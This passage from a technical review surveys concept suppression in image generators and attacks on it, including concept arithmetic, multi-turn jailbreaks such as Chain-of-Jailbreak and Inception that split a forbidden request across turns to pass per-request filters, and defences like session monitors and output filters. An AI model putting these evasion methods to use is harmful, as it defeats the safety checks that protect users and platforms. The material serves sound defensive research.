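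$$g(m) - g(d) = \big[g^*(m) - g^*(t)\big] - \big[g^*(d) - g^*(t)\big] = g^*(t).$$

A projection would work better. If the edit removes the component along the zebra direction from every prompt's guidance, it also removes the zebra's contribution to the mixture, so none of it remains in the difference. Horses would lose whatever they share with that direction. The direction changes as the image takes shape, so a fixed edit to the weights could only approximate the projection.

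### Harmless concepts that become harmful together

Concept arithmetic rebuilds a forbidden concept from permitted prompts. Developers also face the converse problem of blocking a forbidden combination of permitted concepts. For example, a developer may want a model to draw children and wine, but not children drinking wine. Suppressing either concept would be excessive. *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Nie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) named this task concept combination erasing and proposed a method for it, CoGFD.

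The same theme can arise from many combinations, so blocking "kids drink wine" does little if "boys drink beer" still works. CoGFD therefore builds a graph of related combinations. One language model proposes combinations that are equivalent to the given one or included in it, and splits each into its parts. Another checks the proposed relations until it finds no more errors. Building the graph resembles the neighbour searches described earlier, but unlike GrOCE's graph of words, this one records how concepts are related.

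CoGFD then fine-tunes the model to separate each combination $m$ from its parts $c_1, \ldots, c_k$ by minimising

$$\alpha\, e^{-D(m)} + (1-\alpha)\, e^{\sum_i D(c_i)}.$$

$D(p)$ measures how much the edited and original models' noise predictions differ for a prompt $p$, summed over the early denoising steps, and $\alpha$ balances the two terms. The first term shrinks as the edited model's predictions for the combination move away from the original model's, and the second grows if its predictions for any part change.

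Restricting training to early steps matters because the large structures of an image form first. When Nie and colleagues trained on the first quarter of the denoising process, the CLIP score for the target combinations fell from 33.13 to 22.38, while the score for the separate concepts fell only from 31.40 to 29.75. Training on the last quarter lowered the combination score only to 30.97.

To compare specificity fairly, Nie and colleagues suppressed 100 combinations of an object and a painting style, such as a cat in sketch style. They trained each method until a classifier recognised neither the object nor the style in images generated for the target combination. They then tested the same object in other styles and the same style with other objects. The table gives average accuracy in percent. Forget-Me-Not (FMN) and SalUn are also fine-tuning methods.

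| Model | Same object, other styles | Same style, other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| CoGFD | 93.7 | 92.2 |
| SalUn | 91.6 | 42.8 |
| UCE | 87.3 | 73.1 |
| AC | 80.9 | 71.8 |
| FMN | 69.4 | 89.7 |
| ESD | 47.5 | 41.1 |

SalUn apparently suppresses a combination mainly by suppressing the style, and FMN by suppressing the object. CoGFD preserves both fairly well. The researchers also tested ten harmful themes with 100 combinations each. They edited the model on one combination per theme and had people judge images from the other 99. CoGFD produced the fewest inappropriate images for every theme.

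A later test by other researchers was less favourable. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, collected 51 pairs of concepts that are harmless separately but can be harmful together. They tested nine suppression measures on SDXL, a larger successor of Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the ten pairs with the most prompts. With one image per prompt, the unedited model produced the harmful combination for 77.3% of prompts. CoGFD lowered this to 62.4%, and KSCU, the most effective measure, lowered it to 55.4%.

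After the CoGFD edit, the model still drew the separate concepts correctly in 95.4% of images, compared with 95.9% before. But accuracy on unrelated pairs of concepts fell from 88.5% to 74.5%, so the edit seems to have damaged the model's general ability to combine concepts. Zhang and colleagues used default settings and note that most of these methods were designed for Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the result may reflect the move to a new model as much as CoGFD itself.

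Newer models make the problem worse because they follow prompts better. Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew both concepts of a pair in only 48.6% of images and produced the harmful combination in 41.5%. FLUX.1 drew both in 99.4% and produced the harmful combination in 98.4%. OpenAI's GPT-image-2 produced the harmful combination in 84.1% of cases from text and in 66.8% when merging two harmless pictures. An automatic classifier judged the results. Some of the combinations the set counts as harmful are debatable, and not every service would block them. For example, it treats a child and an arcade as underage gambling.

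Filters have the same difficulty as edits, because each object in the picture is allowed on its own. The filter that shipped with Stable Diffusion caught none of the harmful combinations. A prompt filter and an image filter together caught 92.1%, but the published accuracy and precision imply that they also flagged about a third of the harmless images. Training a filter on these combinations helped mainly with pairs it had already seen. One detector caught 90.6% of harmful images when it had been trained on the same pairs, and 68.3% when it had not.

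Combined prompts could also defeat CoGFD. The method trains the model to keep its original guidance for "cat" and for "sketch", and to change only its response to a prompt that contains both. A user who can add guidance from two separate prompts can avoid using such a prompt. If guidance adds up for this pair, adding the two preserved parts produces a cat in sketch style. Nie and colleagues did not test this, but any edit that suppresses a combination and perfectly preserves its parts should have the same weakness.

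### Later defences and newer models

More recent work on suppression covers several concepts in one prompt or stronger single-prompt attacks, but rarely separately weighted prompts. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that aims to remove only the target concept from a prompt, such as one for a yellow car and a green tree. This improves specificity for ordinary requests, but the method doesn't change the model's weights, so an attacker with a private copy could leave it out.

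The defence closest to the projection described above is SubDefense, from *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which is applied to models that have already been edited. SubDefense looks for a small set of directions in the token embedding space that still recall the target, and projects them out. Chen and colleagues report that this makes several edited models more robust, including ones edited with STEREO, and preserves harmless images better than earlier defences. They caution that the target may survive in forms these directions do not capture.

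SubDefense should weaken concept arithmetic if the mixture and the target's name rely on the same directions. But it might not, because the text encoder and the denoising network both transform the embeddings nonlinearly, so a direction missing from the tokens can reappear in the guidance. Chen and colleagues describe only attacks that modify a single prompt. An attacker with a private copy of the model could also restore the original token embeddings.

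No one seems to have published a replication of concept arithmetic on newer models. *EraseAnything++* (2026) suppresses concepts in rectified-flow transformers, the family that includes FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. It reports robustness to ReFlux, Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk, but does not report robustness to combined prompts. The overview of attacks in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (November 2026) covers learned embeddings, adversarial prompts and images, altered starting noise, and fine-tuning on unrelated data, but not combined prompts.

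Petsiuk and Saenko argue that their attacks rely on a general property of diffusion and so are not specific to one model. The attacks could plausibly extend to rectified-flow models, which also build an image in steps from predictions that a user can add and subtract. It is less clear how well guidance from different prompts combines when text and image share the same attention layers, or how widely an edit to those layers affects the model. Autoregressive generators have no denoising steps, so an attacker would have to combine predictions for the next image token instead.

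## Why do successive prompts pass filters that judge each request alone?

Users of online services can rarely combine prompts in one generation, but they can send requests one after another, and many services now base each new image on the conversation so far. On those services, a filter that checks only the newest request has less information than the image generator.

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *UniSAFE*, describe such a conversation with a function. In slightly simplified form, it is

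$$O_t = f(H_{t-1},\, q_t).$$

At turn $t$, the system produces the output $O_t$ from the new request $q_t$ and the history $H_{t-1}$ of all earlier requests and pictures. A filter that judges each request alone receives only $q_t$. Suppose zebras are the suppressed concept and a user asks for dark stripes. If the last picture showed a plain shirt, the result is a striped shirt, but if it showed a white horse, the result looks much like a zebra. The request is identical in both cases, so the filter has to accept both or block both, however well it interprets language. A usable filter accepts the request because most people who ask for stripes do not want a zebra.

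### Where meaning accumulates

The most obvious place where meaning carries over between prompts is the image being edited. Once the image shows a white horse, later prompts don't have to mention the horse or its colour. A service can check the image along with the prompt, but the image seems to have a fairly small effect on what services block.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, paired 660 pictures, half of them harmful, with nine general editing instructions each. Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image blocked 87.1% of requests with harmful instructions, and OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini blocked 81.6%. When the picture was harmful but the instruction was neutral, such as a change of brightness, the models blocked only 24.2% and 22.4%. They also blocked 10.6% and 6.8% of neutral edits to safe pictures, so a harmful picture raised the block rate for neutral edits by about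 14 and 16 percentage points.

These were single, ordinary-looking requests, not attacks, and it is debatable whether a service should refuse to brighten a harmful picture. Sexual images had a much larger effect than other categories, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the long history of research on detecting them. A developer who wants to suppress zebras has no such research to draw on and would probably have to build a detector.

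A user can also take an edited picture to a different service. *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned* (2026) describes attacks in which an image from one model carries unwanted content into a different editor. The second service may have no record of the requests that produced the picture.

Conversation memory can hold information that the current picture does not show. In an example from *Edit-R2* (2026), a user asks the model to remove a microphone from a picture, then to add a bucket to the left of where the microphone had been. The model needs the earlier turn to find the right place. Users can also specify something once for all later edits, such as a colour or a material, without repeating it.

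A series of images can also convey something that no single image shows. A filter for airplanes might pass separate pictures of a wing, a row of round windows and a tail fin, even though together they suggest an airplane. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) studies a more serious case, in which stories become hateful only over several panels. An output filter can catch a finished picture of a zebra, but a series may never include a picture that is objectionable by itself.

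### Why suppressing more words may not help

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability*, give a simple argument for why splitting a request gets it past a prompt filter. Suppose the filter gives every request a harm score and blocks those above a threshold $\omega$. If a forbidden request scores $h$ and its meaning divides evenly over $N$ turns, each turn scores $h/N$, which is below the threshold whenever $N > h/\omega$. With a score of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.2, five turns are enough. They acknowledge that meaning does not divide perfectly evenly, especially over a few turns.

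Suppression that covers the words near a target has a similar problem. Suppose a developer suppresses "zebra" and everything whose text embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it, which we can assume takes care of the synonyms and subclasses. A user then makes three requests, each with a similarity of 0.5 to "zebra" and a similarity of 0 to the other two. If meanings add up like vectors of length 1, the sum has length $\sqrt{3}$, and its similarity to "zebra" is

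$$\frac{3 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.87.$$

The accumulated meaning is well inside the suppressed region, although no single request comes near it. The developer could lower the limit to 0.5, but twelve requests with a similarity of 0.25 would give the same total. Long before the limit was low enough to catch these requests, the edit would damage horses, stripes and white coats, which the developer wanted to keep. As with combined prompts, a more specific edit does not help either, because it leaves these parts intact.

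The similarities are invented, and real embeddings do not add up so neatly. Whether suppression can act on the accumulated meaning also depends on whether that meaning is in text or in an image. If a service condenses the conversation into one written prompt, the prompt may describe a striped white horse or even use the word "zebra", which gives the suppression something to act on. If the model instead receives a picture of a horse and a text request for stripes, an edit trained only on text prompts may do nothing. Methods that respond to the image as it forms might do better, as might an edit trained on image-editing tasks.

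The three main studies of successive prompts tested commercial services, a simulated service with filters, and ordinary open models. None tested a model with a suppressed concept, so their results are direct evidence about filters but only indirect evidence about suppression.

### Chain-of-Jailbreak

*Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Step by Step Editing* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024; published in Findings of the ACL, 2025) reported an early test of successive prompts. Annotators wrote harmful requests for nine safety scenarios, including hate speech, violence and animal abuse. The researchers kept 150 that all four services tested refused when asked directly. They used a language model to help turn these into 1,070 sequences of requests, which they entered by hand on the services' websites. A sequence succeeded if the service did not refuse and at least two of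 three annotators judged the image harmful.

By this measure, 62.3% of sequences succeeded on GPT-4o, 54.8% on GPT-4V, 32.5% on Gemini 1.5 and 27.6% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The paper's abstract gives a success rate of over 60%, compared with 14% for other methods. However, only GPT-4o reached 60%, and the four services averaged about 44%.

The 14% comes from a separate test on 50 of the requests, and was the best result of any of five single-prompt methods on any service. Chain-of-Jailbreak scored between 60% and 86% in that test, but a request apparently counted as a success if any of its sequences worked, and each request had about seven sequences on average. The other methods each had one prompt per request, so part of the gap probably reflects the number of tries. Even so, the rates per sequence in the main test were all well above 14%.

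On Gemini 1.5 Pro, at least one of seven sequences worked for 60% of requests. If each sequence had an independent 27.6% chance of success, that rate would be about 90%. The difference suggests that successes clustered on certain requests and that all seven sequences failed on others.

Most of the benchmark also does not directly test concept suppression. Only 19.3% of the prompt sets work purely with images. The rest involve written text such as slogans, and getting a model to spell out a forbidden sentence differs from getting it to draw a forbidden object. When the sequences edited pictorial elements, the average success rate was 39%, ranging from 11% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 72% on GPT-4o.

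The main results used two editing steps. Wang and colleagues also extended 50 failed sequences to between three and five steps, and the success rate rose with the number of steps. This fits the arithmetic above, in which more steps allow each request to stay further from the target.

The Think-Twice Prompting defence adds an instruction to the user's request, telling the model to describe the image it is about to generate and decide whether that image is safe. The model therefore judges the expected image, which also reflects the earlier turns, rather than the wording of the newest request.

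Wang and colleagues tested the defence on 40 sequences that had succeeded on all four services. Asking only for a description stopped 3% of them on GPT-4V, none on GPT-4o and about half on the Gemini models. Asking the model to decide whether the image was safe was much more effective, stopping 90% to 98%. Asking for both stopped 93% to 100%, with an average of 97%.

Forty sequences is a small sample, and the researchers chose them before adding the defence, so the attacks weren't adapted to it. An attacker who knew about the instruction might try to influence the description. The figures cover only attacks, so they don't show how many harmless edits the same instruction would block.

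OpenAI and Google have since replaced these models. The survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026) notes that ChatGPT used to rely mainly on DALL·E, a separate image model with limited ability to hold a conversation. GPT-4o's own image generation, GPT-Image-1 and GPT-Image-1.5 followed. The survey describes GPT-Image-1.5 as able to use the full context of a conversation.

### Memory as a vulnerability

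Zhao and colleagues, who presented their study at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, concentrated on conversation memory. According to the paper, image services offer this memory in their chat products but not in the programming interfaces that researchers normally use, which treat every request separately. The team therefore built a simulated service called VisionFlow, which they describe as

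$$I = F_{\text{out}}\big(M(\text{Mem}(F_{\text{in}}(Q)))\big).$$

$Q$ is the series of user requests, $F_{\text{in}}$ is the prompt filter, $\text{Mem}$ is the memory, $M$ is the image model and $F_{\text{out}}$ is the output filter. The functions run in the order listed, so the prompt filter checks the requests before the memory joins them, and no filter checks the joined version before the image model turns it into a picture.

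VisionFlow can use three kinds of memory. Buffer memory puts the whole conversation into one long prompt. Summary memory, which the paper attributes to DALL·E 3, has a language model condense the conversation first. Retrieval memory stores earlier requests as vectors and retrieves those most relevant to the newest request.

Multi-turn methods that work on chatbots are poorly suited to attacking image models. These methods usually build up a role or a story that makes the forbidden question seem acceptable, and the story stays in the background of the answer. An image model has no role to play, and cross-attention uses the entire prompt, so the background ends up in the picture. If someone tried to get a zebra through a long story about a biology lesson, the picture might mostly show a classroom.

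Zhao and colleagues confirmed this by adapting a chatbot method called Chain-of-Attack. Their method, Inception, instead spreads the content of the forbidden description over several messages and adds as little else as possible. They tested both on VisionFlow, using Stable Diffusion 3.5, buffer memory, and OpenAI's moderation models to filter prompts and outputs. GPT-4o judged the images, and the success rates are percentages of target descriptions.

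| Method | Set of 100 descriptions | Set of 30 descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Attack (several turns) | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| SneakyPrompt (one prompt) | 12.3 | 10.0 |
| DACA (one prompt) | 9.7 | 16.7 |
| Inception (several turns) | 32.3 | 28.7 |

Inception also needed about 12 queries per description on the larger set, compared with 34 for SneakyPrompt, which searches for replacement words. It failed when it ran out of queries before all its messages had passed the filter, or when too many turns weakened the meaning. In the zebra example, a weakened meaning might produce a white horse standing on a striped rug.

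The researchers then tested three commercial services with prompts they had developed on VisionFlow. Inception succeeded for 48.0% of descriptions on ChatGPT 5 with DALL·E 3, 52.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash with Imagen, and 56.7% on Grok 3 with Aurora. SneakyPrompt reached 18.7% to 27.3% on the same services, and Chain-of-Attack 9.3% to 17.7%. The services' filters are unknown, so it is hard to say why these rates are higher than on VisionFlow.

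Tests with different filters support the explanation that successive prompts pass because filters check each request separately. Inception's average success rate was 45.3% with only a prompt filter, 34.6% with only an output filter and 33.6% with both. These averages cover different selections of filters, but adding OpenAI's text moderator to its image moderator also lowered the rate only slightly, from 30.7% to 28.7%. Output filters do better because the pieces of the description appear together in the image, though Inception still succeeded for 22.7% of descriptions against LlavaGuard, the best output filter tested.

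Attack success also depended on the kind of memory. When the researchers reused successful message sequences with new random seeds, the sequences worked least often with retrieval memory, at 18.7% and 18.0% on the two sets. The rates were 26.3% and 21.3% for buffer memory and 28.0% and 25.7% for summary memory. Retrieval considered only five earlier requests, so it may have lost part of what the user wanted. Memory that works better for ordinary users can therefore also help attackers more.

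Zhao and colleagues tested a memory scanner, which applies OpenAI's moderation model to the whole stored conversation before generation instead of to each request alone. It lowered Inception's success rate only from 32.3% to 27.7% on the larger set and from 28.7% to 21.3% on the smaller one. They suggest that the original concept is hard to reconstruct from the fragments. For example, a conversation about a horse, a white coat and dark stripes need not contain the word "zebra", and a text moderator may not identify the concept even from the whole conversation.

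They also tried describing each finished picture in words and giving the description to a text moderator. Replacing the image moderator with this check raised the attack success rates to 41.7% and 36.0%, while adding it to the existing moderators lowered them to 26.7% and 24.7%. Wang and colleagues had much better results with a description before generation, but they also asked the model to judge safety directly and used different attacks and models, so the two results don't show which approach is better.

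### UniSAFE and newer models

Chain-of-Jailbreak included only requests that the services refused when asked directly, so the success rate for direct requests was zero by design. *UniSAFE*, from March 2026, gives a fairer estimate of how much using several turns raises the success rate of a typical request. Lee and colleagues wrote 781 descriptions of harmful target images and turned them into different kinds of tasks with the same intended result. In one, the model receives a single text request for the image. In another, it receives a harmless picture and a request for one edit. In a third, it generates a harmless picture and then edits it over three further turns.

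Three AI models judged the results, and their combined scores agreed closely with human ratings. The table shows the percentage of harmful results, averaged over the safety categories, for each model that supported all three tasks. GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5 are commercial, and the others are open.

| Model | One text request | One edit to a picture | Four turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
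| Gemini-2.5 | 44.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 73.1 | 57.4 | 53.9 |
| BAGEL | 66.8 | 55.0 | 60.2 |
| UniPic2.0 | 65.3 | 54.9 | 42.7 |
| UniLiP | 60.5 | 36.2 | 46.7 |
| UniWorld-V1 | 59.6 | 45.5 | 36.0 |
| SEED-X | 57.8 | 44.4 | 23.0 |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8 | 44.9 | 17.4 |
| Nexus-GEN | 42.6 | 40.2 | 19.4 |

Four turns raised the rate by about 5 percentage points for GPT-5 and 10 for Gemini-2.5. All three judges found an increase for both models. A single edit produced most of the increase for Gemini-2.5, so the presence of a picture may matter more than the number of turns. GPT-5 was most vulnerable to a different task, merging two harmless pictures, where the rate was 34.8%.

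These increases are much smaller than the Chain-of-Jailbreak results might suggest, partly because the single requests in *UniSAFE* place the harmful element in an ordinary scene, which already gets many of them past the filters. The four-turn conversations also follow a fixed script, whereas Inception reworks whatever the filter blocks. The *UniSAFE* figures are therefore a reasonable estimate for a user who does not adapt, but probably too low for one who does.

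All eight open models, by contrast, had lower success rates over four turns than for one request. This doesn't show that they are safer in conversation, because Lee and colleagues found no sign of working safety filters in any open model they tested, so a user had nothing to get around by splitting a request. They suspect that these models often fail to understand complex instructions and produce something harmless by accident. A low success rate for successive prompts can therefore reflect poor editing ability as well as effective safeguards.

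If that explanation is right, better editing could raise the rates unless the safeguards improve too. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* reports that newer generators completed more of its stories. The commercial models in *UniSAFE* now have successors. Willison (2026), in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, notes that OpenAI's September release follows instructions better across multiple turns. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 With Sharper Pictures And Faster Editing* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept its existing safety checks on prompts and images. The GPT-5 results cannot show whether those checks have kept up with the better editing.

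## What can a defence that sees the whole sequence do?

A monitor that keeps the earlier turns can distinguish a request for stripes on a shirt from a request for stripes on a white horse, but it has no record of what the same user did in another account. Other defences need no history because they check the finished image or act on it during generation. The table compares the information each kind of defence uses and the attacks it can cover in principle.

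| Defence | Works from | Combined prompts | Successive prompts | Repeated attempts | Split across accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session monitor | Prompts and pictures in one session | On a hosted service | Yes | Within the session | No |
| Check or repair of the finished picture | One picture | On a hosted service | If one picture shows the target | One at a time | If one picture shows the target |
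| Suppression during editing | The picture as it forms | Partly | Partly | One at a time | Partly |
| Cross-account monitor | Related requests from many accounts | On a hosted service | Yes | Yes | Partly |

### Monitoring the conversation

In *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (August 2026), Leng, Chu and colleagues tested a session monitor on stories that become hateful only over several pictures. They give an example from a 1936 Nazi children's book. In one illustration, a prosperous couple consults a thin Jewish lawyer. In the next, the couple is poor and the lawyer is fat and rich. Either scene could be innocent by itself, but together they make an antisemitic claim.

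To get current material, the researchers screened 4,151 posts from a 4chan message board and kept 55 stories. They rewrote each one by hand as two to five ordinary-looking prompts, in English and Chinese and in three visual styles, which gave 330 versions. They ran every version three times on five image generators from Google and OpenAI, for 4,950 sessions. If a generator refused a prompt, they sent it once more unchanged.

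The generators completed all the panels in 93.8% to 97.8% of sessions. Human annotators judged 80.4% to 99.0% of the completed stories hateful, with the highest rate for GPT Image 2, which produced a hateful story in about 93% of all its sessions. The two lowest rates came from older models that garbled the Chinese text some stories depended on. In English, all five models had rates of 96.9% or above. As with the open models in *UniSAFE*, the low rates reflected weak ability rather than a working safeguard.

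The monitor is a separate model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which reads all of a session's prompts before the newest one reaches the image generator. If it judges them hateful as a whole, it blocks the request and ends the session. The researchers preferred a separate judge because an image generator often answers a safety question with a picture. When they asked one generator to judge 100 finished stories, it gave the right answer for only 68. (Think-Twice Prompting, from the previous section, relies on the generator's own judgement.)

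Leng and colleagues tested the monitor on 110 hateful prompt sequences and 110 harmless ones with similar settings and characters. It stopped 97.3% of the hateful sequences and 1.8% (two) of the harmless ones. In a second test, the user supplied the first picture, and the monitor examined it along with the prompts. It stopped 92.6% of 969 hateful stories and none of 990 harmless ones.

These results are far better than those of the memory scanner that Zhao and colleagues tested, which made little difference to Inception. The judge may explain part of the gap, since theirs was a moderation classifier rather than a general language model. The attacks also differed: Inception adapts to the filters, but nobody rewrote the story prompts to get past the monitor. Some stories end with a remark that reveals much of the meaning, and the paper reports no run in which the same judge saw only the newest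 prompt, so it is unclear how much of the 97.3% depends on seeing the earlier prompts.

When someone posts a finished story, the platform has only the pictures. The table gives results, as percentages of sets, for detectors tested in this case on the same 969 hateful and 990 harmless sets, either joined into one image or as separate panels.

| Detector | Input | Hateful sets caught | Harmless sets flagged |
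|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | joined | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | separate | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| OpenAI moderation | joined | 7.3 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | separate | 25.9 | 0.4 |
| Q16 | joined | 34.9 | 8.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | joined | 51.5 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | separate | 67.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemini, describing the story first | separate | 76.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemini, describing the story first | joined | 80.2 | 0.3 |
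| Qwen2.5-VL, fine-tuned | separate | 78.9 | 5.9 |

LlavaGuard, the best output filter against Inception, caught none of these stories, in which no single picture has to break a rule. Having Gemini describe the story before judging it helped, and so did fine-tuning Qwen on 400 similar sets. On stories outside its training data, the fine-tuned model caught 76.7% and wrongly flagged 7.1%.

### How many alarms would be right?

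An error rate of 1% sounds low, but hostile sessions are probably rare. Suppose that 1 session in 10,000 is hostile, and that a monitor catches 95% of hostile sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among a million sessions, 100 are hostile, and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary sessions. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%.$$

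About 99 of every 100 alarms therefore concern someone who did nothing wrong. Catching every hostile session would raise the share of correct alarms only to 0.99%. To make half the alarms correct, the developer would have to cut false alarms to about 1 in 10,500 ordinary sessions.

The monitor raised no false alarms on 990 harmless stories, but that does not show it is this accurate. Even if the stories were independent, a monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 0.3% could easily raise none in a sample of that size, and only about 3% of its alarms would be right. The stories are not independent, because they are versions of just 55 originals. Leng and colleagues deliberately made the harmless stories resemble the hateful ones, so ordinary traffic might cause fewer false alarms. It might also cause more, because the monitor judges the session again at every turn, and people who edit pictures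 often take more than five turns.

There would be so many alarms that having people review each one is largely impractical. At OpenAI's 4 billion images a week and an average of ten images per session, a 1% error rate would flag about 4 million ordinary sessions a week. A second automatic check could reduce the number of alarms. If it had the same accuracy as the first and made independent errors, about 47% of the remaining alarms would be correct, but it would miss another five of the 100 hostile sessions. The errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because two models will often flag the same ordinary sessions.

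The service's response to an alarm matters at least as much. Withholding one picture by mistake is tolerable. Ending the session, as this monitor does, is worse, and suspending accounts over such alarms would mostly punish innocent people. They would also struggle to work out what went wrong, because the request that triggered the alarm might be as ordinary as "add dark stripes". False alarms would probably affect some people more often than others. An artist whose comic criticises prejudice needs many of the same scenes as a hateful story, and the harmless test stories do not cover that case.

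Monitoring also requires the service to keep users' prompts and uploads, including private photographs, and human reviewers may have to look at this material. Deleting everything at the end of a session limits the intrusion, but an attacker can then continue from the last picture in a new session.

### Requests from several accounts or services

Most research on attacks split across accounts concerns language models. *Magnet* (2026) found that AI agents refused less often when the same requests were spread over several turns, and even less often when they were spread over separate sessions. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes a defence that retrieves related earlier requests before classifying a new one.

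In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor for cyberattacks. A lightweight model scores how suspicious each request is, and the system groups requests with similar embeddings, whichever account they come from. When several moderately suspicious requests accumulate in one group, a language model examines them together. The system caught split attacks about 30% earlier than a standard monitor and added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. Its advantage shrank as the amount of harmless traffic grew.

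A service that cannot link an attacker's accounts is more limited. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten policies, each allowed to block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same pieces of information that an attacker needed. Every policy either exceeded that limit or failed to stop the attacks. The researchers suggest remedies including reliable identity checks and a cost for opening new accounts, but note that strong identification reduces access and privacy.

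Images are easier to protect against a user who splits the work between accounts. If a user makes a white horse in one account and adds the stripes in another, the second service receives the horse and produces the finished zebra. The user therefore gains little from the split if that service checks its output. This protection doesn't extend to a series of images, because the user can make each panel in a different account and put them together elsewhere.

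Checking only what is visible in an image can also miss hidden content. *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned* placed nearly invisible logos in generated pictures. When Gemini and GPT models later edited those pictures, the logos became visible in 44.4% of cases on average. In this attack, the service that generates the picture targets the user, but any defence that checks an uploaded image only for what a person would notice has the same gap.

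### Checking and repairing the picture

Stable Diffusion's original output filter apparently blocked any image that was too similar to a concept on a list of unacceptable ones. An attacker could evade the filter by moving the image's embedding away from those concepts in any direction.

Das, Duddu and colleagues (2024), in *Espresso*, added an acceptable concept to the comparison. Let $x$ be the image's CLIP embedding, and let $u$ and $a$ be the text embeddings of the unacceptable and acceptable concepts. The filter computes

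$$g(x) = \frac{e^{\tau\cos(x,u)}}{e^{\tau\cos(x,u)} + e^{\tau\cos(x,a)}},$$

with $\tau = 100$, and blocks the image if $g(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\Gamma$. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.27 to "zebra" and 0.24 to "horse". The difference of 0.03 becomes 3 after scaling, which gives a score of about 0.95. To pass, the image must look more like a horse than a zebra to CLIP, and not merely less like a zebra. Das and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP to move the two concepts further apart.

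They then proved that a small change to the embedding cannot reverse the decision. If $m = g(x) - \Gamma$ is the margin by which the filter blocks an image, it still blocks the image after any change $\delta$ with

$$\lVert\delta\rVert \le \frac{2m}{\tau + 2m}\,\lVert x\rVert.$$

The proof limits how fast the score can change. Each similarity, multiplied by $\tau$, changes by at most $\tau/\lVert x\rVert$ per unit the embedding moves, and the score changes by at most a quarter of that for each of the two similarities. Typical embeddings have a length of about 17, so with a threshold of 0.5, the zebra image is safe against changes of up to about 0.15. This is very small compared with the distance between acceptable and unacceptable images, which was at least 7 in the experiments. Das and colleagues call the bound loose.

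The proof also assumes an attacker who can alter the embedding directly. Someone who can only send prompts has less control, so in that respect the filter should be safer than the bound suggests. But the guarantee covers only small changes to images that the filter already blocks, so it does not apply to a zebra in an unusual style that the filter misses.

In tests on prompts from real users, Espresso missed 14% of nude images, 20% of violent ones, 42% of hateful ones and 53% of disturbing ones. An earlier filter missed between 39% and 100%. Espresso wrongly blocked 1% to 8% of harmless images. The SneakyPrompt attack raised the share of missed nude images to 40%, so an attacker would probably succeed within a few attempts. Espresso also worked better when the concept was named precisely. Its score for usefulness on harmless prompts was only 0.37 when the target was "Nemo", perhaps because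 Nemo is both a cartoon fish and a ship's captain, but rose to 0.97 when the target was "Nemo fish".

A service can also repair an unsafe image instead of withholding it. *SafeEditor* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a model that receives a prompt and the resulting image, explains in words whether the image is safe, and edits it if necessary, repeating the process until it accepts the result. On two sets of harmful prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, SafeEditor raised the share of safe images from 85.3% to 94.4%. PromptGuard, a method that rewrites prompts, reached 96.9%, but its images matched the requests much less closely, with a CLIP score of 25.1 compared with 32.6 for SafeEditor and 33.6 with no defence.

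SafeEditor's false-positive rates, between 0% and 0.35%, measure something different from those of ordinary filters, which reached 37.7%. Zhang and colleagues counted an error only if SafeEditor still rejected a harmless image after three rounds of editing, so they did not count harmless images that it altered unnecessarily and then accepted.

SafeEditor repairs an image over several rounds, but it sees only the current prompt and image, not the user's earlier requests. It can catch a zebra that a user built in steps, but not a story told over several pictures. Yang and colleagues argue that a service should also let users edit a harmful picture to make it safer, which a filter that rejects every harmful upload would prevent.

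### Suppression that holds during editing

In most edited models, the target's name triggers the suppression. After ESD has suppressed Pikachu, a user can still upload a picture of Pikachu and ask the model to add sunglasses, because the request never mentions the character. *ACE* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by changing the network's prediction for the empty prompt, which guidance uses whatever the user types.

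They train that prediction to match

$$\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing) + \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing)\big],$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original weights, $c$ is the target and $\eta$ sets the strength. The plus sign looks like a mistake, since it moves the prediction towards the target. But the guidance formula for a user's prompt $p$ can be written as

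$$(1-s)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) + s\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,p),$$

and at the usual scales above 1, the first coefficient is negative. The system therefore subtracts what ACE added, with a strength of $\eta(s-1)$. Training uses latents from pictures of the target, so the network learns to react to what is taking shape in the image.

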